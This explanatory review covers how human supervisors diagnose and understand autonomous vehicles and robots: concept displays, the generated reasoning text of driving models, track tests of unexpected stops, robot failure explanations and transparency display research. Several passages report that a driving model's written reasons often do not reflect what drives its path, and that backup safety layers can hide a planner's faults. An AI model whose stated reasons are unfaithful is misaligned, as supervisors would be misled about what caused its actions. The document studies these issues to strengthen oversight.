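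Foutter and colleagues therefore trained a driving model with a critic that checks more of the model's reasoning: whether the description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the decision and the path follow from the justification. When the researchers altered unusual scenes, the model responded 1.6 times as strongly as an existing leading model. This suggests that the training affected the driving as well as the wording, although the critic measures only whether these steps agree with each other and with the images.

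Developers can also directly adjust how much the text affects the vehicle's path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) notes that fewer than half of one driving model's texts matched the scene, and presents a method that strengthens or weakens the text's effect. The method improved Alpamayo's driving. Reducing the effect of an unreliable text makes sense for safety, but a supervisor who reads the text would then need to know that it had less effect on the path.

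### Open language or fixed concepts

The strongest argument for language is that it can describe a wide range of situations. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree across the road. A model can cite the tree, the clear lane beside it and the dashed line that allows the car to cross as reasons for changing lanes. CW-Net has no concept for a fallen tree, and a row of percentages would not show how the three facts together justify the lane change. People also need no training to read a sentence, and with some robots they can change the action by correcting the sentence.

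*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) contrasts CW-Net's causally faithful concepts with explanations in language that are "understandable but may not be accurate". The tests on ORION and AutoVLA support this concern about accuracy. Alpamayo 1.5 is a partial exception because its text does influence its path, although the path also depends on images that the text may not mention.

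CW-Net's concept scores can also be wrong or misleadingly named, but they give a supervisor better evidence of what caused a stop than a sentence does, because the planner must use the scores and doesn't have to use the sentence. Language is more useful for finding causes that are missing from CW-Net's list of concepts, provided that someone then tests them.

How much a model's sentences explain its actions can also change between versions. In the simulator, false text affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as Alpamayo-R1, although the two models' sentences look much the same on a screen. Developers who want supervisors to rely on such sentences would have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the model.

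## Diagnosing an unexpected action, step by step

A concept reading or a generated sentence gives the supervisor a possible cause, which still needs testing. The safety drivers on the private track did this without a written protocol. Kenny and colleagues set only a rough plan for each day and let surprises happen. They recorded what the drivers said aloud before and after considering the concept readings, and how well they could predict what the car would do if something changed. Their account implies a procedure with six steps:

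1. Notice that something unexpected has happened.
2. State a belief about the cause before consulting the display.
3. Read the display for the moments just before the action.
4. Form a rival explanation from the reading.
5. Find one change for which the two explanations predict different behaviour.
6. Make that change and compare the result with both predictions.

Stating the belief first makes it harder for the driver to decide afterwards that the display only confirmed what they already thought. The fifth step is the hardest, because a test teaches nothing if both explanations predict the same result. The three cases from the track differ mainly in how well the drivers could carry it out:

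| | Near the pickup zone | Beside the cone | In front of the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First belief | The zone made the car stop | The cone made the car stop | The car stopped because it had detected the cyclist |
| Reading | "Close to another vehicle" (CLOSE) was high | "Approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) peaked shortly before the stop | "Close to cyclist" (BIKE) stayed below 1% |
| Rival explanation | Parked vehicles made it stop | The planner registered a vehicle that was not there | The planner was ignoring the cyclist |
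| Change | The driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles | The team removed the cone | None that could separate the two explanations |
| Result | The car set off | The car stopped again in the same place | A later analysis found that the backup safety system had braked |

### Removing the cone

The cone test comes closest to changing only one thing, because the car approached the same spot with just the cone removed. It stopped again in almost exactly the same way. The team aligned the recordings from before and after the removal and calculated the distance between them (smaller means a closer match). The distance was 7.37 for the ASV probability and 1.6 for the car's speed, while random events were more than 200 apart on average.

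The test also ruled out the possibility that the planner had mistaken the cone for a stopped vehicle, because that mistake should have disappeared once the cone was gone. The ASV reading alone could not rule this out, since both the reading and the driver's belief would have been right if the planner had made that mistake.

The cause of the rise in ASV is less clear. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the planner matched the scene with training scenarios of approaching a stopped vehicle. Something else at that spot, perhaps the shape of the road, must have produced the match. Removing the cone could not identify it, and a fault in the map might also have stopped the car twice in the same place. The evidence for ASV is therefore the timing of the peak and the planner's use of the concept scores.

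Tomov, one of the researchers, writes that the explanation helped the team eventually resolve the problem. The planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", so these cases are weak evidence of how often Motional's current cars make such mistakes.

### Moving the car away from the parked vehicles

At the pickup zone, the driver took over, drove the car farther from the parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on. This changed the distance to the vehicles, but also the car's position on the road and the trajectories it could choose from. The result is evidence against the pickup zone as the cause only if the car was still just short of the zone when it set off.

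Restarting the system could also have freed the car. The planner performed worst in simulation when starting from a standstill, and other learned planners have had similar trouble. In *Lab2Car*, Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) tested one that repeatedly got stuck after stopping because it kept planning to stay where it was. If the car at the pickup zone had the same problem, moving it a little and restarting might have freed it regardless of where the parked vehicles were.

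Two further tests would have helped, but Kenny and colleagues report neither. The driver could have switched self-driving off and on again without moving the car. Or someone could have driven the parked vehicles away while the car stayed in place, which would have been equivalent to removing the cone.

The paper reports that CLOSE correlated with the car's speed across 5,545 data points, and that the fitted line correctly predicted when the car would stop and start in this case. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any well-designed car slows down near other vehicles, even if CLOSE doesn't measure its reason for doing so. The CLOSE readings were also explanations made after the fact. The parked vehicles are still the more likely cause, since the reading fell as the car set off. The test was good enough for a driver who only wanted to get moving again.

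### A low reading for a cyclist

The car stopped in front of the cyclist, as it should have. Only the dashboard showed any sign of trouble, and the driver noticed it gradually, over several runs.

In each run, the driver steered manually toward the cyclist and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe. After noticing the low BIKE reading, the driver began switching it on at lower speeds, and continued to do so in a second round of 23 tests. Using lower speeds was a sensible precaution, but it could not show whether the planner was ignoring the cyclist, because the car could be expected to stop either way.

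The reading was also weak evidence because the classifier hardly ever recognised cyclists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner that ignores cyclists gives a low BIKE reading in 99 of 100 encounters. With a good classifier, a planner that takes cyclists into account might give a low reading in only 10 of 100, so a low reading would multiply the odds that the planner is ignoring the cyclist by 99/10, or about ten. With a classifier that nearly always misses cyclists, a planner that takes them into account might still give a low reading in 95 of 100, and the same reading would multiply the odds by only 99/95, or about 1.04.

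The actual reading was closer to the second situation. A driver could not have told the two situations apart without knowing how rarely the classifier recognised cyclists. Knowing this would have given an engineer a reason to check the planner's inputs before anyone drove towards a cyclist.

A better test, which didn't require changing the scene, was to check the planner's chosen trajectory. It should have ended before the cyclist or gone around if the planner was taking the cyclist into account, and might have run straight through if not. The dashboard's map showed both the detected objects and the chosen trajectory, so the decisive evidence may have been on the screen, but a driver approaching a cyclist has little attention to spare for a map.

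### When a backup hides the fault

According to the later analysis, the backup system had braked for the cyclist, so the stop was no evidence that the planner worked.

Heim and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They built Lab2Car, the software that Kenny and colleagues used to run their planner on a real car. Lab2Car turns an experimental planner's rough trajectory into one that the car can follow comfortably and safely, and engineers can choose how much protection it adds. Kenny and colleagues do not identify Lab2Car as the system that braked for the cyclist, but it can hide a planner's faults in the same way.

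Heim and colleagues demonstrated this with a planner called Urban Driver. When they drove it on a private track with Lab2Car ignoring other vehicles, the safety driver had to take over twice in 75 seconds because the car failed to stop for a vehicle ahead. When they switched on the protection against moving obstacles, the driver did not need to take over for safety in about 17 minutes. In simulation, combining this protection with limits that kept the car on the road reduced front collisions from 5.7 to 0.8 per 100 runs. The planner was the same throughout, so someone who judged it by its collisions would have mistaken Lab2Car's effect for an improvement in the planner.

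They suggest two ways to expose such faults. One is to compare the planner's trajectory with the final one, since a large difference means the protection had to intervene. The other is to simulate a recorded moment again with a different level of protection. Simulating the two takeovers this way confirmed that the planner's trajectory would have caused a collision. This counterfactual test puts nobody at risk, but it needs a recording and an engineer, so the driver gets the answer later.

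A supervisor has to check that the planner braked the car before asking why it did. In the cyclist case, the backup system braked, and that system does not use the concept scores. The case therefore contradicts Tomov's statement about the concept display that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it".

Good outcomes may also discourage people from looking for a cause. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet on either the robot or a fair coin, with $2 of their pay at stake. If the robot succeeded immediately after a failure, they considered it as reliable as if it had never failed. This was true for every type of failure in the study, even though one success does not show that the cause is gone.

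### In time for this stop, or for the next one?

How soon a driver can use a diagnosis depends on what the car is doing. At the pickup zone, the car was stationary, so the driver could study the reading, form a theory and act on it within the same incident. At the cone, ASV peaked only shortly before the car stopped, so the reading helped mainly on the next lap. Even the experienced test drivers in the takeover data needed over a second to respond to an alarm, and a percentage takes longer to interpret.

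The cyclist case falls between these two. The reading stayed low throughout each approach, so a driver who already knew what that might mean could have taken over in time. But the driver needed several runs to learn this. MIT News similarly describes the benefit as being able to slow down or take over sooner "in similar situations".

The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports, citing the researchers' project page, that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. The article concludes that nobody has yet shown that the information arrives early enough for drivers to intervene reliably.

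However, a driver does not need a complete diagnosis to become more careful. The driver was right to slow down on weak evidence, well before the analysis established the cause, because starting from a lower speed delays the car by a few seconds, while trusting a planner that ignores cyclists could kill someone.

### Explaining a robot's failure to the person who has to fix it

A robot that stops mid-task usually leaves people more time to diagnose the problem than a moving car does. But the person nearby may know nothing about robots, and may not even know whether they or the robot made the mistake. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), some people who worked with a robot said this uncertainty made its planning errors confusing.

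Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, carried out an early test of what such a person needs to know. They simulated a robot that was supposed to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and made it fail for six different reasons. Each of 70 people without expertise first tried to identify the cause and the solution in six failures with no explanation. They then did the same for 12 more, with one of these kinds of help:

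| Information | Example when an object is hidden |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and context | It could not find the object because something is hiding it |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning but could not find the object |
| All three | It finished scanning but could not find the object because something is hiding it |

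People identified the cause better with an explanation that included context than with no explanation (p = 0.0012) or one without context (p = 0.014). Explanations with context also helped people choose a solution better than no explanation did (p = 0.007). The fullest explanation was especially useful for internal faults, such as a controller error, which were not visible in the pictures.

An explanation with context states the cause, so someone who has just read that the object is hidden can identify the cause without diagnosing anything. Choosing the right solution is therefore a better test of understanding. The explanations were also always correct, because the researchers wrote them.

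In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network generated the explanations for failures in an office that was not in its training data. People identified causes about as well with these explanations as with handwritten ones. They chose solutions better than people who had no explanation, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060).

More recent systems use language models to investigate a failure before explaining it. *RAIDER* (2025) describes one that generates questions about the scene, such as whether another object is in the way, and answers them with software tools. It explained 88.8% of problems correctly. Of its errors, 47.4% came from leaving out a necessary check, as a driver would by blaming the cone without ever removing it. Another 26.3% came from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right information.

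The language model on Besch and colleagues' wheelchair robot suggested a suitable way to recover in 78% of cases when it had access to the robot's records. A model that had only the camera images did considerably worse.

### Causes that a camera cannot show

Inspecting one sensor's data more carefully does not help if the evidence is in another's. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated thousands of robot arm failures, setting the cause of each. In one group, an object slipped out of the gripper because the grip was too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery. They then trained classifiers to identify the cause from different sensors.

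The best classifier using camera images was right 55% of the time, compared with about 35% for guessing. With force and gripper measurements, the best classifier was right 99% of the time. When the robot could not find an object, images alone were enough for 91% accuracy. Part of this difference came from the simulation, which does not show weight or friction in its images. Pathak and Krishna did not test whether people watching the robot would do better than the image classifiers.

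They also found a classifier that gave the right answers for the wrong reason. It identified the cause of failed placements in 99.8% of cases, but in only 60.5% when the camera had moved. One of the causes was a container out of reach, which the classifier had learned to recognize by where the container appeared in the picture. As with the stop for the cyclist, something else had compensated for what the system failed to learn, in this case the camera's fixed position.

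Six small, openly available models that process images and text did no better from camera images than always guessing the most common cause. Their "cannot be determined" answers were not a reliable sign of uncertainty either. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that the researchers checked, moving that option from the end of the list to the beginning cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%. When the researchers added the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause. Larger models may do better still, but no model can determine a force from an image that does not show it.

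### When the robot should ask

A robot that is unsure of its diagnosis can ask a person, which takes up that person's time. Pathak and Krishna calculated when this is worthwhile. In their example, a correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time, and no useful answer in the remaining 15%. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is correct, the expected costs are

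- acting at once: 11 − 10p
- asking first: 6 − 1.5p

Asking and acting have the same expected loss when p, the probability that the robot is right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected loss is 5.4 units if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. One that is right 80% of the time should act, with an expected loss of 3.0 instead of 4.8.

The models did not follow this rule. They asked about equally often even when the penalty for asking was up to four times as large. Asking was still useful. After one answer, the four models with results for this test identified 70–81% of causes correctly, which is roughly how reliable the answers were. Those answers came from a script that knew the true cause, whereas a real person at a desk might have only the camera images and would then be guessing as well.

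The robot's choice of whom to ask for help also matters. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), a nursing robot chose between a remote operator at a screen and a local one wearing an augmented-reality headset. Either operator had to interrupt another task to help. After every failure, the robot's software updated its estimates of what each operator could handle.

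### More than one cause

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when a failure has two causes. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) examines a robot that uses tools with two hands and sometimes gets blocked because its hands are badly timed, because it pushes too weakly, or both. The researchers replayed 386 blocked attempts in the same simulated world with different corrections:

| True cause | Attempts | Repaired by better timing | Repaired by pushing harder | Repaired by both together |
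|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 133 | 127 | – | – |
| Force | 134 | – | 81 | – |
| Timing and force | 119 | 3 | 0 | 81 |

Someone who tried each correction separately on the attempts in the last row would usually have concluded that neither timing nor force was the problem. A method that named a single cause repaired 211 of the 386 attempts within two tries. Another method first applied the correction that matched its diagnosis and, if that failed, applied both corrections together. It repaired 297. A method that knew the true cause also repaired 297, but it repaired more of them on the first try (289 against 200).

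The cone test has the same limit. If the planner had reacted to both the cone and a vehicle that was not there, either one might have been enough to stop the car, and removing the cone would have changed nothing. The test showed that the car would stop there without the cone, but not that it would ignore a cone elsewhere. To find that out, the driver would have to place a cone on a stretch of road where the car normally keeps going.

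### Naming the cause or prescribing the repair

Once someone has found the cause, they can tell the robot only the cause or also how to fix it. *LEAF* (2026) compares the two for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, measuring how often the model recovered from a failure when given different amounts of information. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered in 43.3% of cases when told only that it had failed, and in 53.3% when also told the size of the error. Adding the hidden physical cause raised the rate to 93.3%, but also adding a repair that had worked in simulation lowered it to 83.3%.

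When given only the cause, the model in the logs made its own plan and adjusted it as the robot touched things. When also given a ready-made repair, it tended to carry out the steps mechanically, even when the object had shifted slightly, which may explain the drop in performance. The effect of the added repair is uncertain, since the drop for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was under three percentage points, but naming the cause helped every model considerably.

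These were AI models, and people may use such advice differently. Das and colleagues gave their participants causes but no instructions, so they did not test whether people would follow a prescribed repair as rigidly.

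## What to show, how much and when

When the test car stopped for the cyclist, its dashboard map may have shown the decisive evidence, but the driver was busy watching the cyclist. Information on a screen helps only if the supervisor has time to read it and can tell which part matters. The designer must therefore choose the content, the level of detail, the timing and the form, such as a picture, a sentence, a sound or a number. These choices limit each other. A written list of reasons may suit a ship that will start turning in six minutes, but not a car that will brake in two seconds.

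### Actions, reasons and outcomes

A common guide to content is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe its three levels:

- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals and plans.
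- **Level 2** covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers the outcomes it predicts, its chance of success and its uncertainty about them.

The display's levels match the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, comprehending and projecting. In a person, each part builds on the one before, but the display's levels are independent, so a designer can show predictions without reasons.

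Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a delivery van that is blocking its lane. Another car is approaching from the front and leaves no room to pass, so the self-driving car plans to stop and wait. In this invented example, its screen could show:

| Level | On the map | In words | A mistake the supervisor could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planned path, ending 8 metres behind the van | "Stopping behind van" | The car should have turned off before the van |
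| 2 | A red outline around the other car | "Oncoming car, no room to pass" | The "oncoming" car is parked |
| 3 | A dotted path around the van | "Passing in about 6 seconds; 20% chance that the van leaves first" | A cyclist is following the oncoming car, so the gap will open later |

If the oncoming car were actually parked, a supervisor who saw only level 1 would not notice the error, because stopping behind a van is reasonable. Level 2 would reveal it. Level 2 also lets people contribute what they know. Chen and colleagues describe an operator who learns that a plan rests on three constraints, knows from other sources that one no longer matters, and tells the agent to ignore it.

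Under this scheme, the lit drives in R5's plan tree were mostly level 1 information. The test car's dashboard showed both level 1 information (the chosen trajectory) and level 2 information (the concept readings).

Chen and colleagues report a test of the levels with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched their surroundings for threats while keeping track of the robot, and each used four versions of its display. Predictions, the third level, made the most difference. With all three levels on the screen, people understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better than they did with levels 1 and 2 alone. Seeing the expected consequences of an action apparently helped them understand the reasons for it. The choice of display had a modest effect on comprehension, explaining about 6% of the variation in scores.

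The fourth version added uncertainty, as haloes around the icons, and this brought no further benefit. Participants' workload did not differ between the displays.

### What 17 experiments found

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched systematically for experiments that compared more and less transparent agents in safety-critical work. They found 17, about half of them military and none older than 2014. They sorted the results by what people had to do:

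| Task | Experiments | Situation awareness | Mental workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Only one measured it, with mixed results | No change | Mostly better decisions, but no clear effect on speed |
| Supervise the agent and step in when necessary | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower | Mostly better |
| Only monitor the agent | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly measured |

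The benefits of transparency were clearest when people had a decision to make. In three of the experiments with proposals, transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones. Supervisors need this result most, because an explanation that made every proposal more convincing would also lead people to accept more incorrect ones.

Only two of the 17 studies in the review found that additional information increased workload, so the review does not support the idea that it usually overloads people. No study found that it reduced situation awareness, although several found no improvement.

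However, the evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Twelve studies tested people without relevant expertise, typically students, and only four tested people who worked in the domain, such as nuclear operators and airline pilots. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people. Some studies reported so few statistics that van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect.

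The way researchers measure awareness can also affect the result. They can pause a simulation and ask participants what is happening, or ask them afterwards how aware they felt. One experiment used both methods and found an improvement only with the first. Asking afterwards may measure confidence more than awareness. Similarly, R5's viewers often said they understood the robot when they did not.

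### What each layer of a ship's display added

Ships give a supervisor more time than cars do, so they are a good place to test detailed displays. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed a radar screen for people who supervise software that steers a ship away from others. They based its content on an analysis of the navigator's task. The analysis involved observing and interviewing 11 navigators, according to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

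The software first collects data, then analyses them and then decides. The designers reversed this order for the display, because a supervisor first needs to know whether the software can avoid the collision at all. Each layer adds to the one before:

| Layer | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, the ship's current and next actions, and "GW" if it intends to give way |
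| Analysis | The ship on a collision course in red, another relevant ship in orange, the type of conflict, the directions in which there is room to manoeuvre, and the factors behind the choice of a safe speed |
| Input | A marker and a type for every detected ship, and the state of the sensors |

In one example, two ships are meeting head-on. The decision layer shows that the supervised ship will turn 12 degrees to starboard. The analysis layer shows which ship it is avoiding and which other ship it must account for during the turn. The input layer lets a navigator who sees a fishing boat nearby check whether the software has detected it.

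Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, then tested four versions of such a display on 34 navigators, who interpreted 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The versions varied in how much they revealed of the software's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. But once the display included the software's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. Complex traffic made everything harder, except that it did not reduce comprehension of the software's reasoning when the display was transparent. Explanations of the software's reasoning therefore seem most valuable in complicated situations, when a supervisor may also be short of time.

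On a ship, that trade-off is often acceptable, since a few extra seconds matter little when the planned track covers 18 minutes. In a car, those seconds could be all the time the driver has to act. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying the results to time-critical tasks. The navigators also only had to interpret what the software was doing. Their better awareness would probably help them intervene, but the experiment did not have them take over the ship.

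A later study by Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, had less encouraging results. It used a ship simulator to test layers of labels, diagrams and simulations of what would happen next. Nautical students and licensed navigators preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen. However, the layers did not improve every level of awareness, and Madsen and colleagues noticed a tendency toward passive decision-making. Navigators who can see a complete and sensible-looking plan may stop working out their own.

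The two experiments used different displays and participants, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. A person also has to attend actively to interpret a situation for an experimenter, while a navigator on a simulated bridge can let the software continue.

Selecting the reasons more carefully could reduce reading time. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes contrastive explanations for this purpose, because the full logic behind a manoeuvre is often too complex to convey to a navigator. A contrastive explanation might cover only why the ship is turning instead of slowing down.

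### Before, after or on request

Explaining an action before it happens gives the supervisor a chance to stop it. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles* (2025), a systematic review of 59 articles, recommends this timing but adds that researchers still need to establish the best moment. The supervisor may not yet see what an explanation refers to if it comes too early, and one that comes too late competes with the action for the supervisor's attention.

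An explanation given after the action can correct the supervisor's mental model before the same situation comes up again, which is mainly how the concept reading at the traffic cone helped. Later explanations can also contain more detail because they come at a calmer moment.

The third possibility is to wait until the person asks. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, compared this with giving the reasons unprompted. They put 30 people in a driving simulator, in a car that drove itself but sometimes asked them to take over. A voice assistant told them about upcoming events in one of two ways:

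- The *proactive* assistant said what was happening and why in a single message.
- The *on-demand* assistant said only what was happening, and gave the reasons if the driver asked.

Each person drove with both assistants. The information was always accurate for one group and accurate 67% of the time for the other.

Drivers found the on-demand assistant more natural and thought it responded faster, perhaps because its first message was shorter. But the accuracy of the information had a clearer effect on their behavior. Drivers with accurate information took over faster than those with unreliable information, whichever assistant they had. They also complied with more takeover requests, but only when they had the on-demand assistant.

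These results support keeping messages short for the driver's comfort, but they do not show that drivers take over faster when they can ask for reasons. The experiment was small, and all its messages were spoken. A written reason that stays on the screen might work differently, because the driver can ignore it at first and return to it later.

Explanations on request also don't help in a silent failure, because the driver has no reason to ask. The vehicle therefore has to show its planned path without a request, even if it explains the path only on request.

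There is a lot of research on cars, but it offers limited guidance for supervisors. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed 25 studies of explanations in automated vehicles. Twelve of them concerned fully autonomous vehicles, whose passengers have nothing to supervise, and only four gave people a second task that competed for their attention. A safety driver cannot listen to a long explanation at leisure, as a passenger can. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, still list timely explanations among the main topics for future research.

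### Pictures, words, sounds and numbers

The same content can take more or less attention depending on its form. In one experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, people guided a simple robot along a track. The robot described in text what it had detected and how it would turn. In a more transparent version, it added that it was turning to avoid a collision. People's awareness did not improve, and their workload rose, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. Anyone who had read that there was an obstacle on the left and that the robot would turn right could already infer the reason for the turn.

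Sound leaves the eyes free, but listeners cannot skim it. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of a collision-avoidance system in which longer spoken messages cancelled out the benefit of high reliability. The review of 59 articles recommends combining forms of explanation only when they carry different information, and otherwise using visual explanations alone. In the van example, a sound could draw attention to the change of plan while the map showed the new path, but reading the map's text aloud would add no information.

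People can misread even a precise number if they don't know its threshold. On the test car's dashboard, a reading of 80% counted as active for one concept and inactive for another. A driver who doesn't remember both thresholds would find "on" or "off" easier to interpret correctly. But those labels would hide how close a reading was to its threshold, which an engineer might need to know.

Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that visual explanations had a more positive effect when they described the situation than when they told people what to do. People can follow an instruction without looking at the situation, which a description leaves them to judge for themselves.

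### When extra information makes performance worse

Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment with a convoy of robotic vehicles, which provides the clearest evidence that more transparency is not always better. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes to people who were busy with several other tasks. It gave one group no reason, a second group a short reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third group both the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

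The short reason improved people's choice of route and made them less likely to accept suggestions uncritically. Adding the age of the information removed both benefits, and people performed about as well as those given no reason. This may have been due more to ambiguity than to the amount of information. Fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened, and someone busy with other tasks has little time to decide which is more likely, so they may just accept the suggestion.

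In a follow-up, participants had information about both the original and the suggested route, so they could compare the routes themselves and had little need for the agent's reasons. The reasons no longer helped overall, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency.

Skraaning and Jamieson, in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found a similar reversal among licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. In their first two experiments, the displays showed what automatic controllers were doing, with some of this information placed next to the components being controlled. Operators reported a lower workload, noticed more faults and reacted to them faster. Their awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which the displays also explained why equipment had failed.

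In the third experiment, an agent ran whole procedures and had separate displays. The benefits disappeared, and operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the new displays drew their attention away from the plant. A supervisor who studies the agent's screen can miss an event that the agent has also missed. However, the experiment changed both the kind of automation and the position of the displays, so it is unclear which change caused the problem.

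*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) goes further and recommends hiding such information by default. In the study, 24 US Army aviators did four tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. Software estimated how busy they were and either took over tasks or suggested doing so. In half the sessions, a panel showed this estimate and the thresholds at which the software would act. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made it harder for the aviators to understand the situation and predict what would happen next.

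Their published averages support only part of this conclusion:

| Measure | Without panel | With panel |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Widening of the pupils, a sign of effort | 9.3% | 5.6% |

Comprehension was slightly lower with the panel, but projection was about twice as high. Self-rated workload was almost the same, and the pupil measurements suggest less effort. The aviators also scored better on handling several tasks efficiently with the panel. Unless there is an error in the published table, the study is poor evidence that transparency overloads people.

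The aviators' results on control are more consistent. Their comprehension averaged 0.84 when they decided whether to hand over a task and 0.64 when the software took it over without their approval. Deciding may have kept them informed about who was doing what.

### Supervising several vehicles

An operator of several vehicles has less attention for each one, so the time it takes to read the reason for a decision should matter more. If each reason takes two seconds to read, an operator who checks one per minute from each of ten vehicles spends a third of the time reading.

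Transparency has nevertheless mostly helped in experiments with several vehicles. Chen and colleagues describe one by Mercado and colleagues (2016), in which students chose between plans that an agent proposed for a team of unmanned vehicles. The students made the best decisions when the display included reasons, predictions and uncertainty, and they were no slower and reported no higher workload.

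*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of a similar task with a different display. People again made the best decisions with the most detailed version, but they took longer to respond. The earlier display showed the information in text, a pie chart and the vehicle symbols on the map. The later one moved most of it to a separate area below the map, which may have slowed people down. It also showed uncertainty separately from the other predictions, giving people one more item to consider.

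In two other experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, operators supervised drones while searching for targets. The display showed the drones' past, present and projected flight paths, and the drones could send short messages about what they were able to do. Operators had better awareness and, despite the extra information, a lower workload, because a drawn flight path saved them from calculating where a drone would be.

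These operators were choosing plans or steering drones away from hazards, so they had a use for what they read. The results may not apply to someone who watches many vehicles that rarely need help.

### Why the results on uncertainty and reliability conflict

Showing uncertainty helped in the planning experiments but not with the squad robot, plausibly because the tasks differed. Someone choosing between two plans can prefer the one with the more certain outcome, while someone who only watches a robot cannot act on the information.

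The form of the display may also matter. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, compared five early studies and found that people rated the first planning display as easier to use when it showed uncertainty, but rated the redesigned display as less easy to use when it did. Bhaskara concluded that some transparency seemed to help, but that the studies did not establish how much or which type of information to show.

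Studies also conflict on whether transparency helps when the agent is unreliable. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Entin and Entin on software that helped people recognise targets. The most transparent version led to the best performance when the software was reliable and the worst when it was not. But in 2008, Seong and Bisantz found that transparency reduced the harm done by unreliable software. This may be because the extra information sometimes exposes errors and sometimes only makes wrong advice more persuasive. For example, if a vehicle reports "Oncoming car, no room to pass", a driver who can see that the car is parked will notice the error, but the message will make the error sound reasonable to someone who cannot see the road.

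### Design rules

The evidence supports the following rules, with different degrees of confidence:

- **Keep the planned action visible and put the reasons behind it.** Reasons slowed down the 34 navigators in van de Merwe and colleagues' ship experiment, so a driver should be able to read the plan without reading them.
- **Include the expected outcome.** Predictions improved comprehension and projection in the squad-robot experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, and Madsen and colleagues' navigators preferred them.
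- **Put information about the agent where the supervisor is already looking.** Skraaning and Jamieson's operators benefited from information beside the plant's components but not from separate agent displays, although the type of automation also differed.
- **Remove details that people can interpret in more than one way.** In the RoboLeader experiment, one ambiguous detail cancelled the benefit of a useful reason.
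- **Show uncertainty when it can change a decision.** It helped people choose plans in the experiments by Mercado and Stowers and their colleagues, but not people who were only monitoring the squad robot.
- **Keep spoken messages short and offer the reasons on request.** Taylor and colleagues' drivers found this more natural, though it did not clearly make them take over faster.
- **Test the display with an agent that makes mistakes.** Entin and Entin's most transparent display was the best with reliable software and the worst with unreliable software, so a test with a faultless agent could have led a designer to choose the most dangerous version.

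## What remote assistants of driverless vehicles can see

The safety driver at the cone could compare the concept readings with the road outside. A remote assistant has only what the vehicle transmits, so the screen has to show the road as well as explain the vehicle's decisions. Companies publish much more about who their assistants are than about what the assistants see.

### From a request to an answer

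Aurora, Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and three other developers described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. Most of them follow roughly the same sequence:

1. The vehicle's software meets a situation it finds ambiguous. It may stop or keep driving in the meantime.
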